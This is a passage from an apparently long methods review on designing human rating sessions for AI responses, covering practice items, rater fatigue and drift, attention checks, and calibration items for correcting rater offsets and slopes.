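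The checklist probably does influence the overall rating, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. In the checklist group, the same people marked the errors and gave the overall rating, so someone who disliked a response could mark it down on both. The second group's ratings came from people who hadn't marked the errors, which lowers the correlation between errors and ratings even if the checklist has no influence.

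The models' average ratings avoid this problem. Falcon 40B narrowly led MPT 30B without the checklist (3.79 to 3.76), but MPT led with it (3.77 to 3.66). MPT's responses had fewer errors of relevance, formatting and consistency, so the change is in the direction expected from priming, though it is small enough to be chance.

Shuffling does not reduce priming, because the checklist comes before every response. The checklist is useful if the team wants raters to give factual accuracy more weight than they usually would. If the team wants to measure what users prefer without prompting, raters should give the overall rating before they see the checklist, or different people should give it.

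### How many practice items

The obvious way to help people with their first ratings is to show them some responses before the ratings count. Wang and Pananjady's rule gives a rough estimate of how many to show. They represent prior knowledge as items the participant has already seen, which also describes practice items. If n practice responses are a random sample of the session's responses, the expected gap between the ratings two responses would get in the first real position is n/(n + 2) of the gap after a very long session.

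| Practice responses | Share of the eventual gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 91% |

People who have used a chatbot before will benefit less from practice than the table suggests, because they will start above zero. At the pace of the text raters in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, ten practice responses would take nearly 7 minutes. Another ten would add little, because the benefit of each additional response falls quickly.

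The only direct estimate of how long raters take to settle comes from sport. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2013), in *Calibration processes in a serial talent test*, had 30 people rate videos from a talent test in different orders and found bias within the first nine performances but stable ratings after that. This agrees well with the table, though a paragraph of legal advice may take longer to judge than a short video. In the translation ratings described earlier, the influence of neighboring items faded, which also suggests that people need time to settle.

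Recent AI studies use 5 to 30 practice items. *ESC-Skills* (2026), on emotional support, used 5, and *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used 20. For a session of 40, 5 to 10 seems reasonable, and 5 is probably enough if the practice items cover the full range.

### Showing both ends of the range

*A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations* (Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach, 2015) tested whether it helps to show judges the range of performances before they start grading. Fifty-seven handball coaches graded 20 videos of young players from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), with a new random order for each coach. Some coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test. The table shows how often coaches gave the best or the worst grade, with the results for dribbling and gymnastics combined.

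| Coaches | First ten videos | Last ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no examples | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Saw both extremes first | 9.3% | 8.2% |

Coaches who had seen the examples did not show the early shortage of extreme grades. However, no group watched four ordinary performances, so we don't know whether the examples had to be extreme or whether any four videos would have had the same effect. The result also depends on how an extreme grade is defined. When the researchers also counted the second-best and second-worst grades as extreme, they no longer found an early shortage in gymnastics among coaches who hadn't seen the examples. Giving extreme grades more often also doesn't necessarily make the grading more accurate.

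Even so, four examples take little time, and both range-frequency theory and the idea that raters want to keep room at the ends of the scale predict that they should help. *EduIllustrate* (2026), a study of AI-generated lessons with diagrams, showed its 20 raters one good and one poor example for each of seven qualities. Any poor examples should be about as bad as the worst responses in the session, but no worse, for the reasons given earlier.

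Participants also need to know that the practice examples cover roughly the range of responses they will rate, or they may still save the ends of the scale for something more extreme. The practice examples can be labeled as marking the ends of the scale because they won't appear again. The earlier advice against such labels applies to responses that participants will rate in the session.

### Feedback

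Many projects tell participants how well they did on the practice items. *ESC-Skills* gave reference scores for them. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of the safety of AI tutors, let annotators start only after they had agreed with the official labels on at least 80% of 15 or 30 practice cases. In other projects, the raters discuss their scores with each other. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored ten responses separately and then discussed any disagreement of two or more points on a 0-to-3 scale. The three raters in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) did the same for five voice conversations, with a moderator.

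Feedback on practice items makes sense when the question has a right answer or the team has written a definition that everyone must apply. An annotator who overlooks unsafe advice, for example, needs correcting. But when participants are rating their own preferences, feedback can push them toward the team's. If a participant gives a chatty answer 80 and the screen then shows a reference score of 55, they learn that the team dislikes chatty answers and will probably mark down the next one. The reference score may also anchor their later ratings. Agreement between participants will go up, and the team may mistake this for better data when the ratings actually reflect its own opinion.

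Feedback on preference ratings should cover only the mechanics of using the scale. The software can tell raters that they have used only the top tenth of the slider, or that they seem to have read it backward.

### Discarding the practice ratings

The practice ratings shouldn't be used as preference data, since they come from the period that practice is meant to get people through. *EduIllustrate* and *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* both kept their practice items out of the final results. The ratings are still worth storing because they show who misunderstood the task. If everyone rates the same items, they also give a first indication of who is strict.

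People may not take a practice round seriously if they know it doesn't count. A team can avoid this by showing a few labeled examples and then treating the first five or so responses of the session as practice without telling the raters. These responses should be extra, because discarding the first five ratings from a shuffled session of 40, where the two responses in each pair are scattered, will lose nearly five of the 20 pairs.

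### When the organizer's examples set the standard

A serious objection to practice items is that whoever picks them decides what everyone will regard as good. Fasold and colleagues acknowledge that coaches who see last year's best and worst players will grade this year's players by last year's range. They expect that range to change little from year to year, which is more plausible for young handball players than for AI models.

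Under Wang and Pananjady's rule, unrepresentative practice items could distort many later ratings. If one group practiced on ten responses that were all worse than a middling one, and another group on ten that were all better, a middling response would score 66 in the first group and 34 in the second by the 20th real response. By the 40th, the scores would be 60 and 40. If people remember only about the last 12 items, as Parducci and Wedell concluded, the difference would disappear well before the 40th response, but it would still have affected the early ratings.

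Without practice items, raters still base their standard on the first few responses in the session. If each rater sees the responses in a different random order, that standard varies from person to person and the errors average out. A single set of practice items gives everyone the same error, as a single fixed order does.

Much of the shared error cancels within preference pairs, just as a strict participant's offset does. Examples do harm when they differ in style as well as quality. If both good examples are long and formal and both bad ones are short and casual, participants may conclude that the team wants length and formality. They would then favor the longer response in many pairs, and a reward model would learn that preference.

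A team can reduce this risk by having a small pilot group rate the responses, then drawing examples at random from the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones instead of picking favorites. Each group of examples should include more than one style, such as a short good answer along with a long one.

The team can also prepare several practice sets, perhaps ten, and assign them to participants at random. The choice of practice items then varies between participants, as the order of the responses does. If people who practiced on different sets later prefer different kinds of response, the team can see how much its examples influenced them.

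## Fatigue, practice and drift as a session goes on

After the first few responses, participants have a working idea of what the scale means, but their ratings can still change. They may get tired, improve at the task, or slowly become stricter or more generous. Several of these changes can happen at once, and they affect preference data differently.

### Telling the changes apart

| Change | Sign in the data | Effect on preference pairs |
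|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Agreement with known answers or with other raters falls | More labels are wrong at random |
| Practice | Time per response falls while agreement holds steady or rises | None, or slightly better labels |
| Drift in severity | The average rating falls (stricter) or rises (more lenient) | Stricter raters favor the earlier response, more lenient ones the later |
| Drift in spread | The standard deviation of ratings shrinks or grows | Few labels change, but the size of a gap becomes misleading |

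These signs mean little unless each participant sees the responses in a separate random order. If everyone sees the same order, the average rating may fall because the later responses are worse.

Faster answers alone don't prove fatigue. Someone who takes 100 seconds over the first pair and 60 over the last may have learned the layout of the screen and stopped rereading the instructions, or may have started to skim. The times are the same in both cases, so the team also needs a measure of accuracy. Preferences have no answer key, so the nearest substitute is how often a participant prefers the same response as most other people who rated that pair. A drop in agreement doesn't prove fatigue either, because careful people whose standards drift in different directions will also disagree more.

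### Twenty pairs of AI responses

Broukhim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on AI responses. They recruited 106 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific, paid them $12 an hour, and assigned half to read responses and half to listen to them. Each session began with an attention check that paired a sensible response with a nonsensical one. Excluding the twelve people who preferred the nonsensical response left 94. The researchers asked each of them to rate 20 pairs, drawn from a pool of 100 and shown in random order.

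The average rating showed no significant trend. Converted to points, audio ratings rose by an estimated 0.1 between the first pair and the last (95% confidence interval about −3.4 to +3.5). Text ratings rose by an estimated 3 points or so, and the published figures imply an interval from just below zero to between 6 and 7. A small upward drift among people who read the responses is therefore quite possible. Text was also the only condition with a nominally significant trend in a follow-up analysis of smaller sets of prompts.

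If text ratings do rise by 3 points over a session, the later of two responses scattered through the session gains about 1 point on average over the earlier one, and the difference between adjacent responses hardly changes.

Participants also got much faster over the session, with the time per pair falling by about 43% for text, from roughly 100 seconds to 60, and by about 26% for audio. Listeners had less room to speed up because the software made them play each response in full the first time. Since ratings stayed steady as people sped up, Broukhim and colleagues interpret the change as growing efficiency rather than declining effort. In support of this, few people dropped out, and participants found the text and audio tasks about equally difficult even though audio took much longer.

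The order of the two responses in a pair had a clearer effect. The second response's 2.6-point advantage, mentioned earlier, is the estimate for audio, and the estimate for text, 3.1 points, is not significantly different. The analysis assumes that this advantage stays constant throughout the session, so it can't show whether tired participants favor the second response more.

### What a steady average can hide

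A steady average rating rules out a large shift in severity, but it is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate. A participant who stopped reading halfway and left every slider near 75 would barely change the average, because it is already in the 70s. If one participant in five did this for the second half of the session, a tenth of the labels would be arbitrary. In the running example, the better response would then win about 66% of the time instead of 68%.

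In a follow-up experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, participants heard both the earlier conversation and the responses in a single synthetic voice. Ten of the 22 participants gave ratings with a standard deviation below 10 points, compared with 7 of 46 in the original audio group on the same prompts. The variance due to differences between the responses was 12, compared with 109 in the original group. The trend over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so looking at the average alone would not have revealed how little the ratings varied.

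When Broukhim and colleagues divided these participants at the median time per pair, the faster half's ratings showed no measurable differences between responses, while the slower half resembled the original audio group. A participant who works much faster than everyone else is therefore more worrying than one who speeds up during the session. However, the analysis was unplanned and the group was small, and the narrow range of ratings may have been there from the start rather than developing through fatigue.

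Tired participants might also take shortcuts, which would be worse for preference data than random answers. Longer responses got higher ratings, by about 5 points per standard deviation of length for text and 3.5 for audio. If people rely more on length as they tire, the extra errors will all favor long responses, and a reward model will learn from them. The main analysis doesn't let the effect of length vary over the session. Anyone with the public data could add a term for this and check whether agreement falls between the first ten pairs and the last ten.

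### Longer runs of the same label

A much longer project gives stronger evidence that quality declines. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of 500. Two of them agreed on a given tweet about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the last, or 0.92 and 0.60 when corrected for chance agreement.

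The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were labeling automatically.

Longer runs don't necessarily mean less thought, though. If the labels are independent and the shares of the different labels are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected run length is

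1 / (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)).

The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so a careful annotator's runs of the same label would average about 1.6 tweets even with the tweets in random order. In a batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive labels, they would average 1.85. The longer runs could therefore come from a less even mix of tweets. They could also come from drift in severity, if a student gradually began to call mildly negative tweets neutral. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch and recalculating the runs would show the length to expect from the mix of labels alone, and only runs longer than that need another explanation.

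The students' labeling speed and agreement changed at different times. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. The largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after speed had leveled off. Tweets on which all three students agreed took about as long to label as tweets on which they differed. These results are good evidence against using speed-up as a measure of fatigue.

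The time between the students' labels for a tweet was the strongest predictor of their agreement. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches were much more spread out because the work ran from March to late May, through deadlines and exam preparation. Students who label the same tweet in the same minute may also be sitting together and comparing notes, although the study describes their work as independent. The decline in agreement may reflect fatigue, scheduling, a drift in standards or less contact between the students. These results don't show whether ratings change between the 10th and 40th response of a single sitting.

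### Individual accuracy curves

Accuracy is easier to track when people sort photographs, because each photograph has a right answer. CIFAR-10H contains human labels for 10,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Each of its 2,571 crowdworkers labeled 200 images, with 10 attention checks mixed in. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) wanted realistic patterns of decline for testing software that decides when to hand a case to a human expert, so they searched CIFAR-10H for people whose accuracy fell.

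Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for 18 workers, or 0.7% of the total. Chance would produce one or two such drops among workers of average accuracy (95%) and more among less accurate ones. Harder images didn't cause the drops, since other workers stayed accurate on the same images.

Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 for their main experiments because the curves had distinct shapes:

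- Worker 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply.
- Worker 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120, then recovered fully.
- Worker 54 improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered.

These curves show that people can lose accuracy in very different ways, and that a straight line fitted to a session can miss a serious lapse. They don't show how common fatigue is, because Mou and colleagues chose these workers because they got worse and don't report how many others improved by as much. Most people evidently kept going without much trouble in a task this easy. Judging two long answers to a medical question takes more effort per item, so the low rate may not hold there.

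Mou and colleagues cite a larger decline in medicine. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Specificity alone can't show whether fatigue made the radiologists less accurate or they became more willing to call a doubtful image abnormal. In the second case, they would also catch more cancers, and the change would be in severity rather than accuracy.

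### Ratings that rise with experience

Some people become more generous the longer they have been rating. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (2018), O'Connor and Cheema found this in television judging, university grades and ratings of short stories. They argue that evaluation gets easier with practice, and that people mistake that ease for merit in what they are judging.

The short-story experiment is the most convincing because its 168 participants read the stories in random order. They rated ten stories over two weeks, one a day, and tended to rate each story more highly than the one before, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*. They said that rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but they didn't think they had become more generous.

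The other evidence covers much longer periods. Scores from the same three judges on *Dancing With the Stars* rose over 20 seasons, and professors' average course grade rose from a B+ to an A− over about 20 repetitions of a course. O'Connor and Cheema checked whether better dancers, better students or general grade inflation explained the increases, but it is hard to rule out every other change over so many years.

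Broukhim and colleagues found flat ratings even though their participants also became quicker. The two findings may still be compatible, because the short-story effect may be small and rating one story a day is very different from rating 40 responses in half an hour. The results for text are also consistent with a rise of several points. It is reasonable to expect a slight upward drift within a session and to check for a larger one when the same people return over several weeks.

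Randomizing the order doesn't stop this inflation, as the Association for Psychological Science warns, but it does mean that every response's average rises by about the same amount, so comparisons between responses remain fair. The inflation causes more trouble when a team compares an old model rated in March with a new one rated by the same people in June, because the new model will seem better even if it isn't. O'Connor suggests telling raters about the pattern and giving them an explicit standard to follow. Repeating some responses without telling raters would help to measure the drift, which a team can then remove statistically.

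### Strain shared by many raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, whereas drift and fatigue are usually thought of as problems of individual participants. Their main concern is distress rather than tiredness. Raters who spend long periods on disturbing material, under pressure and with little support, might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that move on to practical advice.

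They describe two ways this strain could affect preference data. Workers might carry it over from another job, such as labeling violent content for the same contractor. Or the preference task might include many prompts about abuse, self-harm or other crises. Preferences should then shift within a session as the share of such prompts rises.

Suppose unstrained raters are evenly split between a comforting answer and a practical one, while 65% of strained raters prefer the comforting one. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, the comforting answer wins 53% of the time. With 100 independent labels, the random error is about 5 points, which hides the 3-point shift. With 10,000 labels, the random error falls to half a point, but the shift is still 3 points.

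The raters don't need to influence each other for this to happen. It is enough that the strain tends to push them the same way. If their judgments are also correlated, for example because they work for the same contractor, the shift becomes harder to detect. For clusters of n raters whose judgments have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by

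1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With five clusters of 200 people and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The random error in the percentage is about 7 points rather than 1.6. A team could easily overlook a 3-point shift that its reward model still learns.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, and the percentages and the correlation are illustrative, so none of this establishes that strain has affected any model. Most of the public evidence of psychological harm comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from comparing AI responses.

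The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how quickly and how strongly the answers validate the user. The pilot would cover three versions of one open model from successive stages of its training. It would test whether these measurements are reliable, not whether strain caused any difference. Testing the cause would require either an experiment that varies the conditions or records of who rated what, when, and after how much distressing material. A team that runs its own sessions could keep such records. Stable preferences over time for the same kinds of prompts would count against the hypothesis.

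### Choosing the length of a session

None of these studies randomly assigned people to sessions of different lengths, so they can't show when ratings of AI responses begin to deteriorate. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that sessions of up to an hour are viable for both text and audio. Their audio sessions averaged 47 minutes and their text sessions only 27, so an hour is a much larger extrapolation for text. Because they measured the average rating, their results suggest that severity was stable at those lengths but don't show that ratings were accurate.

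A session of 20 text pairs, or 40 responses, is therefore a sensible starting point, though its length in minutes matters more than the number of responses. The responses in that experiment were mostly short and harmless, but 40 pages of code would take far longer to judge. The PRISM task took much longer than these text sessions, although its live conversations may be less monotonous.

A team can look for the limit in its own data. With random orders, each pair appears early for some participants and late for others, so the team can compare how often participants agree with the majority in the first ten pairs and in the last ten. With 50 participants and agreement of about 65%, the difference has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The team would probably detect a drop of 8 or 9 points, but it would need about 400 participants to detect a drop of 3.

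The comparison of early and late ratings should include only people who finished the session. Those who leave early are probably the most tired or bored, so their departure could make the late ratings look better. In two of the follow-up experiments by Broukhim and colleagues, only 72% and 80% of participants finished. The comparison would still describe only people willing to finish. To learn whether 60 minutes is too long, the team should assign some participants to 30 minutes and others to 60, and count dropouts as part of the result.

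### Breaks

The evidence for breaks comes from working days, which are longer than rating sessions. Mou and colleagues describe a study that compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior colleagues had reviewed. The two versions became less similar as the day went on and somewhat more similar again after lunch, but this recovery was smaller toward the end of the week. The pattern fits fatigue and partial recovery, although the kinds of case may also have changed during the day. The study doesn't show whether a two-minute rest helps someone who has been reading chatbot answers for 15 minutes.

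An optional pause halfway through a half-hour session has little downside and seems worth offering. It should fall between prompts, not between the two responses to the same prompt, so that any change in the participant's standard affects both responses equally.

Dividing the work over several days reduces fatigue, but each new session may need its own practice items while the participant settles into the scale again. Standards may also drift between sessions, and some participants won't come back. One sitting is probably better for 40 short responses, but several are clearly better for 200, preferably within a few days rather than spread over a term as in the Setswana project.

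### Attention checks and stopping rules

A single attention check at the beginning catches people who never intended to read but misses those who stop reading later. Checks spread through the session do better, though they still miss short lapses. Of the 18 CIFAR-10H workers whose accuracy fell sharply, nine passed the official threshold of 75% on the attention checks. Worker 1004 passed nine of ten. A lapse covering a tenth of the session will contain only one of ten evenly spaced checks on average, so a worker can fail that check and still pass overall.

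For a session of 20 pairs, one attention check in each quarter seems reasonable, but no study here establishes the best number. The checks shouldn't distort the other ratings. A nonsensical response is easy to spot, but it extends the range of quality and may push the ratings of ordinary answers closer together, as range-frequency theory predicts. A safer check replaces a response with a short message asking the participant to move both sliders to the far left.

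The team should decide what a failed check means before it sees anyone's preferences. One option is to discard the pairs a participant rated after the last check they passed, and to end the session after a second failure. This removes the bad ratings without losing the good ones from someone like worker 454, who was reliable for more than half the session.

Participants should be excluded for speed only when it is implausible. Someone who submits ratings ten seconds after a 600-word answer appears would have had to read 3,600 words a minute. Taking 40% less time than at the start is normal. Using only a narrow part of the scale is also a poor reason for exclusion by itself. On one set of prompts, about one participant in seven in the main text and audio groups gave ratings with a standard deviation below 10 points, and some of them may have thought that most of the answers were good.

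Participants often know they are tired before it shows in the data. Broukhim and colleagues gave their participants a button for leaving early. Such a button works best if people who use it are still paid for the time they spent, because tired participants have an incentive to keep rating if they must finish to be paid.

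## Calibration items that link sessions

Suppose one session's ratings average 72 and another's average 64. The first participant may be more generous or may have seen better responses, and the team can't tell which from the averages alone. If some responses appear in both sessions, the team can compare how the two participants rated them. Calibration items are responses that a team places in several sessions for this purpose, or repeats within one session.

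A team that forms preference pairs only within sessions has less need for shared items, because each participant's personal offset cancels when two of their ratings are compared. A participant who uses a narrow range of the scale shrinks the gap between two ratings without reversing their order. Shared items matter more when the two responses in a pair come from different sessions, or when a team compares a new model's scores with scores it collected months ago. Drift and inattention can mislabel pairs even within a session, so a team needs separate calibration items for them.

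### Different items for different jobs

Every session needs the same ordinary responses, covering a range of quality, so that the team can compare scales. The same participant has to rate a response twice, early and late, for the team to detect drift. The team also needs a response with a defect that any careful reader would notice, to check attention.

One item rarely works well for measuring strictness, detecting drift and checking attention all at once. Nearly everyone scores a badly damaged response close to 0, so its rating reveals little about how strict they are. A superb response is a poor choice to repeat, because a participant who gave it 98 the first time can't score it much higher even if they have become more generous. A middling response is best for detecting drift, but people disagree about middling responses, so a low rating doesn't prove that someone stopped reading.

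Some projects use "calibration" to mean a practice round in which raters discuss their scores, as in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. This discussion changes the raters' standards, whereas calibration items measure them.

### Estimating an offset

The simplest estimate of a session's offset is

offset = average of (rating in this session − reference value),

taken over the shared items. The reference value can be an item's average rating across all sessions, or a score that earlier raters agreed on. If a participant rates four shared items 78, 55, 90 and 41, and their reference values are 70, 50, 80 and 40, the differences are 8, 5, 10 and 1. The estimated offset is 6, so the team subtracts 6 from every rating in the session.

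With 15 points of noise in each rating, the standard error of this estimate is 15/√n for n shared items. The table also gives the chance that a true offset of 8 points would be statistically significant, and the extra time the shared items would take at the pace of the text raters studied by Broukhim and colleagues.

| Shared items | Standard error of the offset | Chance of detecting an 8-point offset | Extra time |
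|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 points | 22% | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 4.7 points | 39% | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 3.4 points | 66% | 14 minutes |
| 40 | 2.4 points | 92% | 27 minutes |

Five items therefore can't reliably reveal an 8-point offset, because the estimate could easily fall anywhere from −5 to 21. Even with twenty items, the offset would go undetected a third of the time.

A noisy estimate can still be worth using if the offsets are large. Personal offsets in the data from Broukhim and colleagues typically differed from the average by about 13 points, and subtracting a five-item estimate reduces that error to 6.7 points. But if the true offsets typically differ by only 5 points, as they might between two sessions with the same person, the correction adds more error than it removes.

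The usual remedy is to subtract only part of the estimate. If V is the variance of the true offsets, the best share to subtract is

V / (V + 225/n),

where 225 is the noise variance, 15². With five items, the share is 79% when offsets typically differ by 13 points and 36% when they differ by 5. The remaining errors are then about 6 and 4 points, so the partial correction helps in both cases.

### Adding a slope

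Participants also differ in how much of the scale they use. A team can allow for this by fitting a straight line to the shared items:

rating = a + b × reference value + noise.

Here b is the slope. With a = 35 and b = 0.5, the participant gives a rating of 80 to a response with a reference value of 90, and a rating of 50 to one with a reference value of 30. To undo this, the team subtracts 35 from each rating and divides the result by 0.5.

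The slope estimate is more precise when the items vary more in quality. Its standard error is 15 / (√n × the standard deviation of the reference values). If that standard deviation is 20 points, twenty items give a standard error of 0.17, which is too large to reliably tell a participant who uses 80% of the normal spread from one who uses all of it. Halving the standard deviation doubles the standard error. Dividing ratings by a slope of 0.5 also doubles their noise, so correcting them with a badly estimated slope can make them less accurate than leaving them uncorrected.

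Five well-spread items are still enough to catch someone who reads the slider backward. That person's slope is near −1, and the standard error of the slope with five items is about 0.34.

### The same translations on the same slider

WMT, an annual machine translation competition, has produced unusually clear evidence of how differently people use a 0–100 scale. In 2022, its organizers gave every annotator for a language pair the same set of up to 100 translated segments in the same order. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) analyzes these sets for six language pairs, with 8 to 17 annotators each.

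One English–Japanese annotator never gave a score below 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Another scored 98 of the 100 segments within three narrow ranges: 53 between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34. In the most extreme case, an annotator scored all 100 segments between 83 and 87.

The interface partly explains why some annotators bunched their scores. The 2022 slider had seven evenly spaced tick marks, four of them with descriptions such as "Most meaning preserved", and these annotators' scores bunched at the ticks or halfway between them. In earlier years, the ticks were at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the scores bunched there. Annotators were not randomly assigned to the sliders, but there is no other obvious reason for the bunches to have moved with the ticks.

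Bunching is one source of the false preferences described earlier, because an annotator who means "perfect" both times may leave the slider at 98 for one response and 100 for another. Knowles and Lo cite earlier work in which one point on the slider was about six pixels. An offset or slope correction doesn't fix this, since both preserve the shape of a participant's ratings. For the annotator who stayed between 83 and 87, a slope correction would turn tiny hand movements into large differences in ratings. Clearer instructions might help more. Knowles and Lo point out that nobody had told the annotators whether to stay close to the ticks or use the space between them.

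Annotators also disagreed about which translations were better. The median rank correlation between two annotators, where 1 means identical rankings, ranged from 0.14 for English–Chinese to 0.48 for English–Czech. One pair of English–Japanese annotators had a correlation of −0.10. Correcting for how annotators use the scale cannot remove this disagreement, and some of it may be legitimate.

Knowles and Lo found some support for calibration when they compared each annotator's scores on the calibration set with their later scores. The annotators mostly kept to the same range and general distribution, and those who bunched their scores tended to keep doing so. The comparison was visual, but it suggests that 100 segments are enough to show roughly how someone will rate thousands more. Knowles and Lo therefore recommend basing any rescaling on the calibration set. WMT had sometimes rescaled each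 batch by its own average and spread, which can give two equal scores from the same annotator different adjusted values. In the worst cases, the rank correlation between an annotator's original and rescaled scores fell to 0.76.

### Comparing translations across 14 languages

Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether translation between English and Zulu was as good as translation between English and Portuguese, but the people who could judge one couldn't judge the other. Randomization can't solve this problem, so *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* used shared items.

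All the evaluators knew English, so the shared items were in English. Each item paired a machine translation into English with a human translation of the same sentence, and evaluators rated how closely the two matched in meaning, from 1 to 5. The 1,000 pairs covered the whole range of scores, and earlier raters had agreed on a score for each. If the consensus average was 3.0 and an evaluator's average was 3.2, the evaluator was too lenient by 0.2, so 0.2 was subtracted from all their scores. To compare languages, Licht and colleagues took the median rating of each item among a language's evaluators, averaged these medians, and shifted the language's scores by the difference between that average and the consensus average.

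Some shifts were large for a five-point scale. The score for translation from Slovenian into English fell from 4.88 to 4.47. Portuguese rose only from 4.61 to 4.65 but moved from fifth place to second. Licht and colleagues found the new rank more plausible, given the language's similarity to English and the large amount of training data.

They had no true scores to test the method against, so they compared the results with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. Calibration raised the correlation with BLEU from 0.797 to 0.854 across both directions of translation, from 0.897 to 0.946 into English, and from 0.711 to 0.772 out of English. This is decent evidence that the shifts removed real differences in severity, but it comes from only 14 languages, and BLEU is a crude measure of quality.

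Licht and colleagues also fitted a slope. They used human translations as a second fixed point, assuming these are equally good in every language. The correlation with BLEU was then 0.839, which is higher than with no correction but lower than with the simple shift. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a slope is harder to estimate than an offset.

They acknowledge a weakness in their method, which is that comparing two English sentences is a different task from comparing an English sentence with a Zulu one, and a person could be strict at one and lenient at the other. Teams that rate chatbot answers in one language don't have this problem, because their shared items can be the same kind of text as the other items they rate.

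### Later use in translation and chatbot evaluation

Calibration sets became common in large translation projects. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) again used 1,000 items. *IndicTrans2* (2023), on Indian languages, used 50, with ten from each score level. If an evaluator's ratings have a standard deviation of about one point around the consensus, the standard error of their average is 0.03 with 1,000 items and 0.14 with 50. An average that is 0.2 points too lenient would therefore be clear with 1,000 items, but with 50 it could be due to chance.

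*SeamlessM4T* (2023), on speech translation, gives calibrated average scores for 24 languages, but its percentages of sentences that scored at least 3 or 4 come from uncalibrated ratings. Shifting scores works poorly with cutoffs because subtracting 0.2 from every score to correct for a slightly lenient evaluator would push every sentence rated exactly 3 below the cutoff of 3.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026) used a newer version of the same scale and treated evaluators' ratings as preferences. About 49,000 pairs each contained two translations of the same sentence that the evaluators hadn't seen side by side. The consensus scores differed in 57% of the pairs. If the same people rated both translations, an offset correction wouldn't change any of those preferences.

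In chatbot evaluation, recent calibration sets are mostly used to align AI judges with people. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) uses conversations that people have already scored to adjust an AI judge's scores until their distribution resembles the human one. This makes averages easier to compare, but even a judge that assigned scores at random could match the human distribution after rescaling. A team therefore also needs to check whether the judge and the people agree on individual conversations.

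*GANDR* (2026), on legal question answering, shows how a single offset can mislead. Two people and an AI judge scored 120 answers from six systems on a five-point scale. For one system, both people's scores averaged 3.15 and the judge's averaged 3.50. For another, the people's average was the same, but the judge's was 2.90. An offset calculated from the first system's answers would have lowered the judge's scores for the second, which were already too low. With only 20 answers per system, chance may account for some of this. More clearly, both people gave a 5 to every answer that the judge had given a 4, although there was no general bias across the scale. Comparing averages would obscure this disagreement about a single step.

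### Calibration items have a context too

A participant rates a shared item alongside the other responses in the session, so the estimated offset reflects both the person's severity and the effect of those responses. In the earlier range-frequency example with w = 0.5, a middling response scored 62 in a mostly weak session and 38 in a mostly strong one. If its reference value is 50, the estimated offsets are +12 and −12, even if the same person rated both sessions.

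Removing those offsets works for middling responses, because the context shifted their ratings by exactly that amount. But the best response scored 100 in both sessions, because no other response in either was better. The correction changes its score to 88 in the weak session and 112 in the strong one, so identical responses end up 24 points apart.

Shared items at several quality levels would expose the problem, because the middling ones would show a large offset and the extreme ones none. But correcting each level separately requires enough items at each level, and few sessions have room for that. Giving every session the same mix of quality is easier, and the shared items help a little. In a session with 20 shared responses and 40 others, a third of the responses are already the same as in every other session.

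### Hidden repeats

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats to check for drift in an unusually subjective task. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology and labeled each one annoying, legitimate or unsure. They did this in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 uses from early in a person's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers.

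The first annotator gave 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) the same label as before, and the second did so for 67 (84%). Much of this agreement could be chance, because most labels were "legitimate". Labels assigned at random, in the proportions each annotator used on papers from 2026, would match about 65% of the time for the first annotator and 62% for the second. The changes didn't go strongly in one direction. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away.

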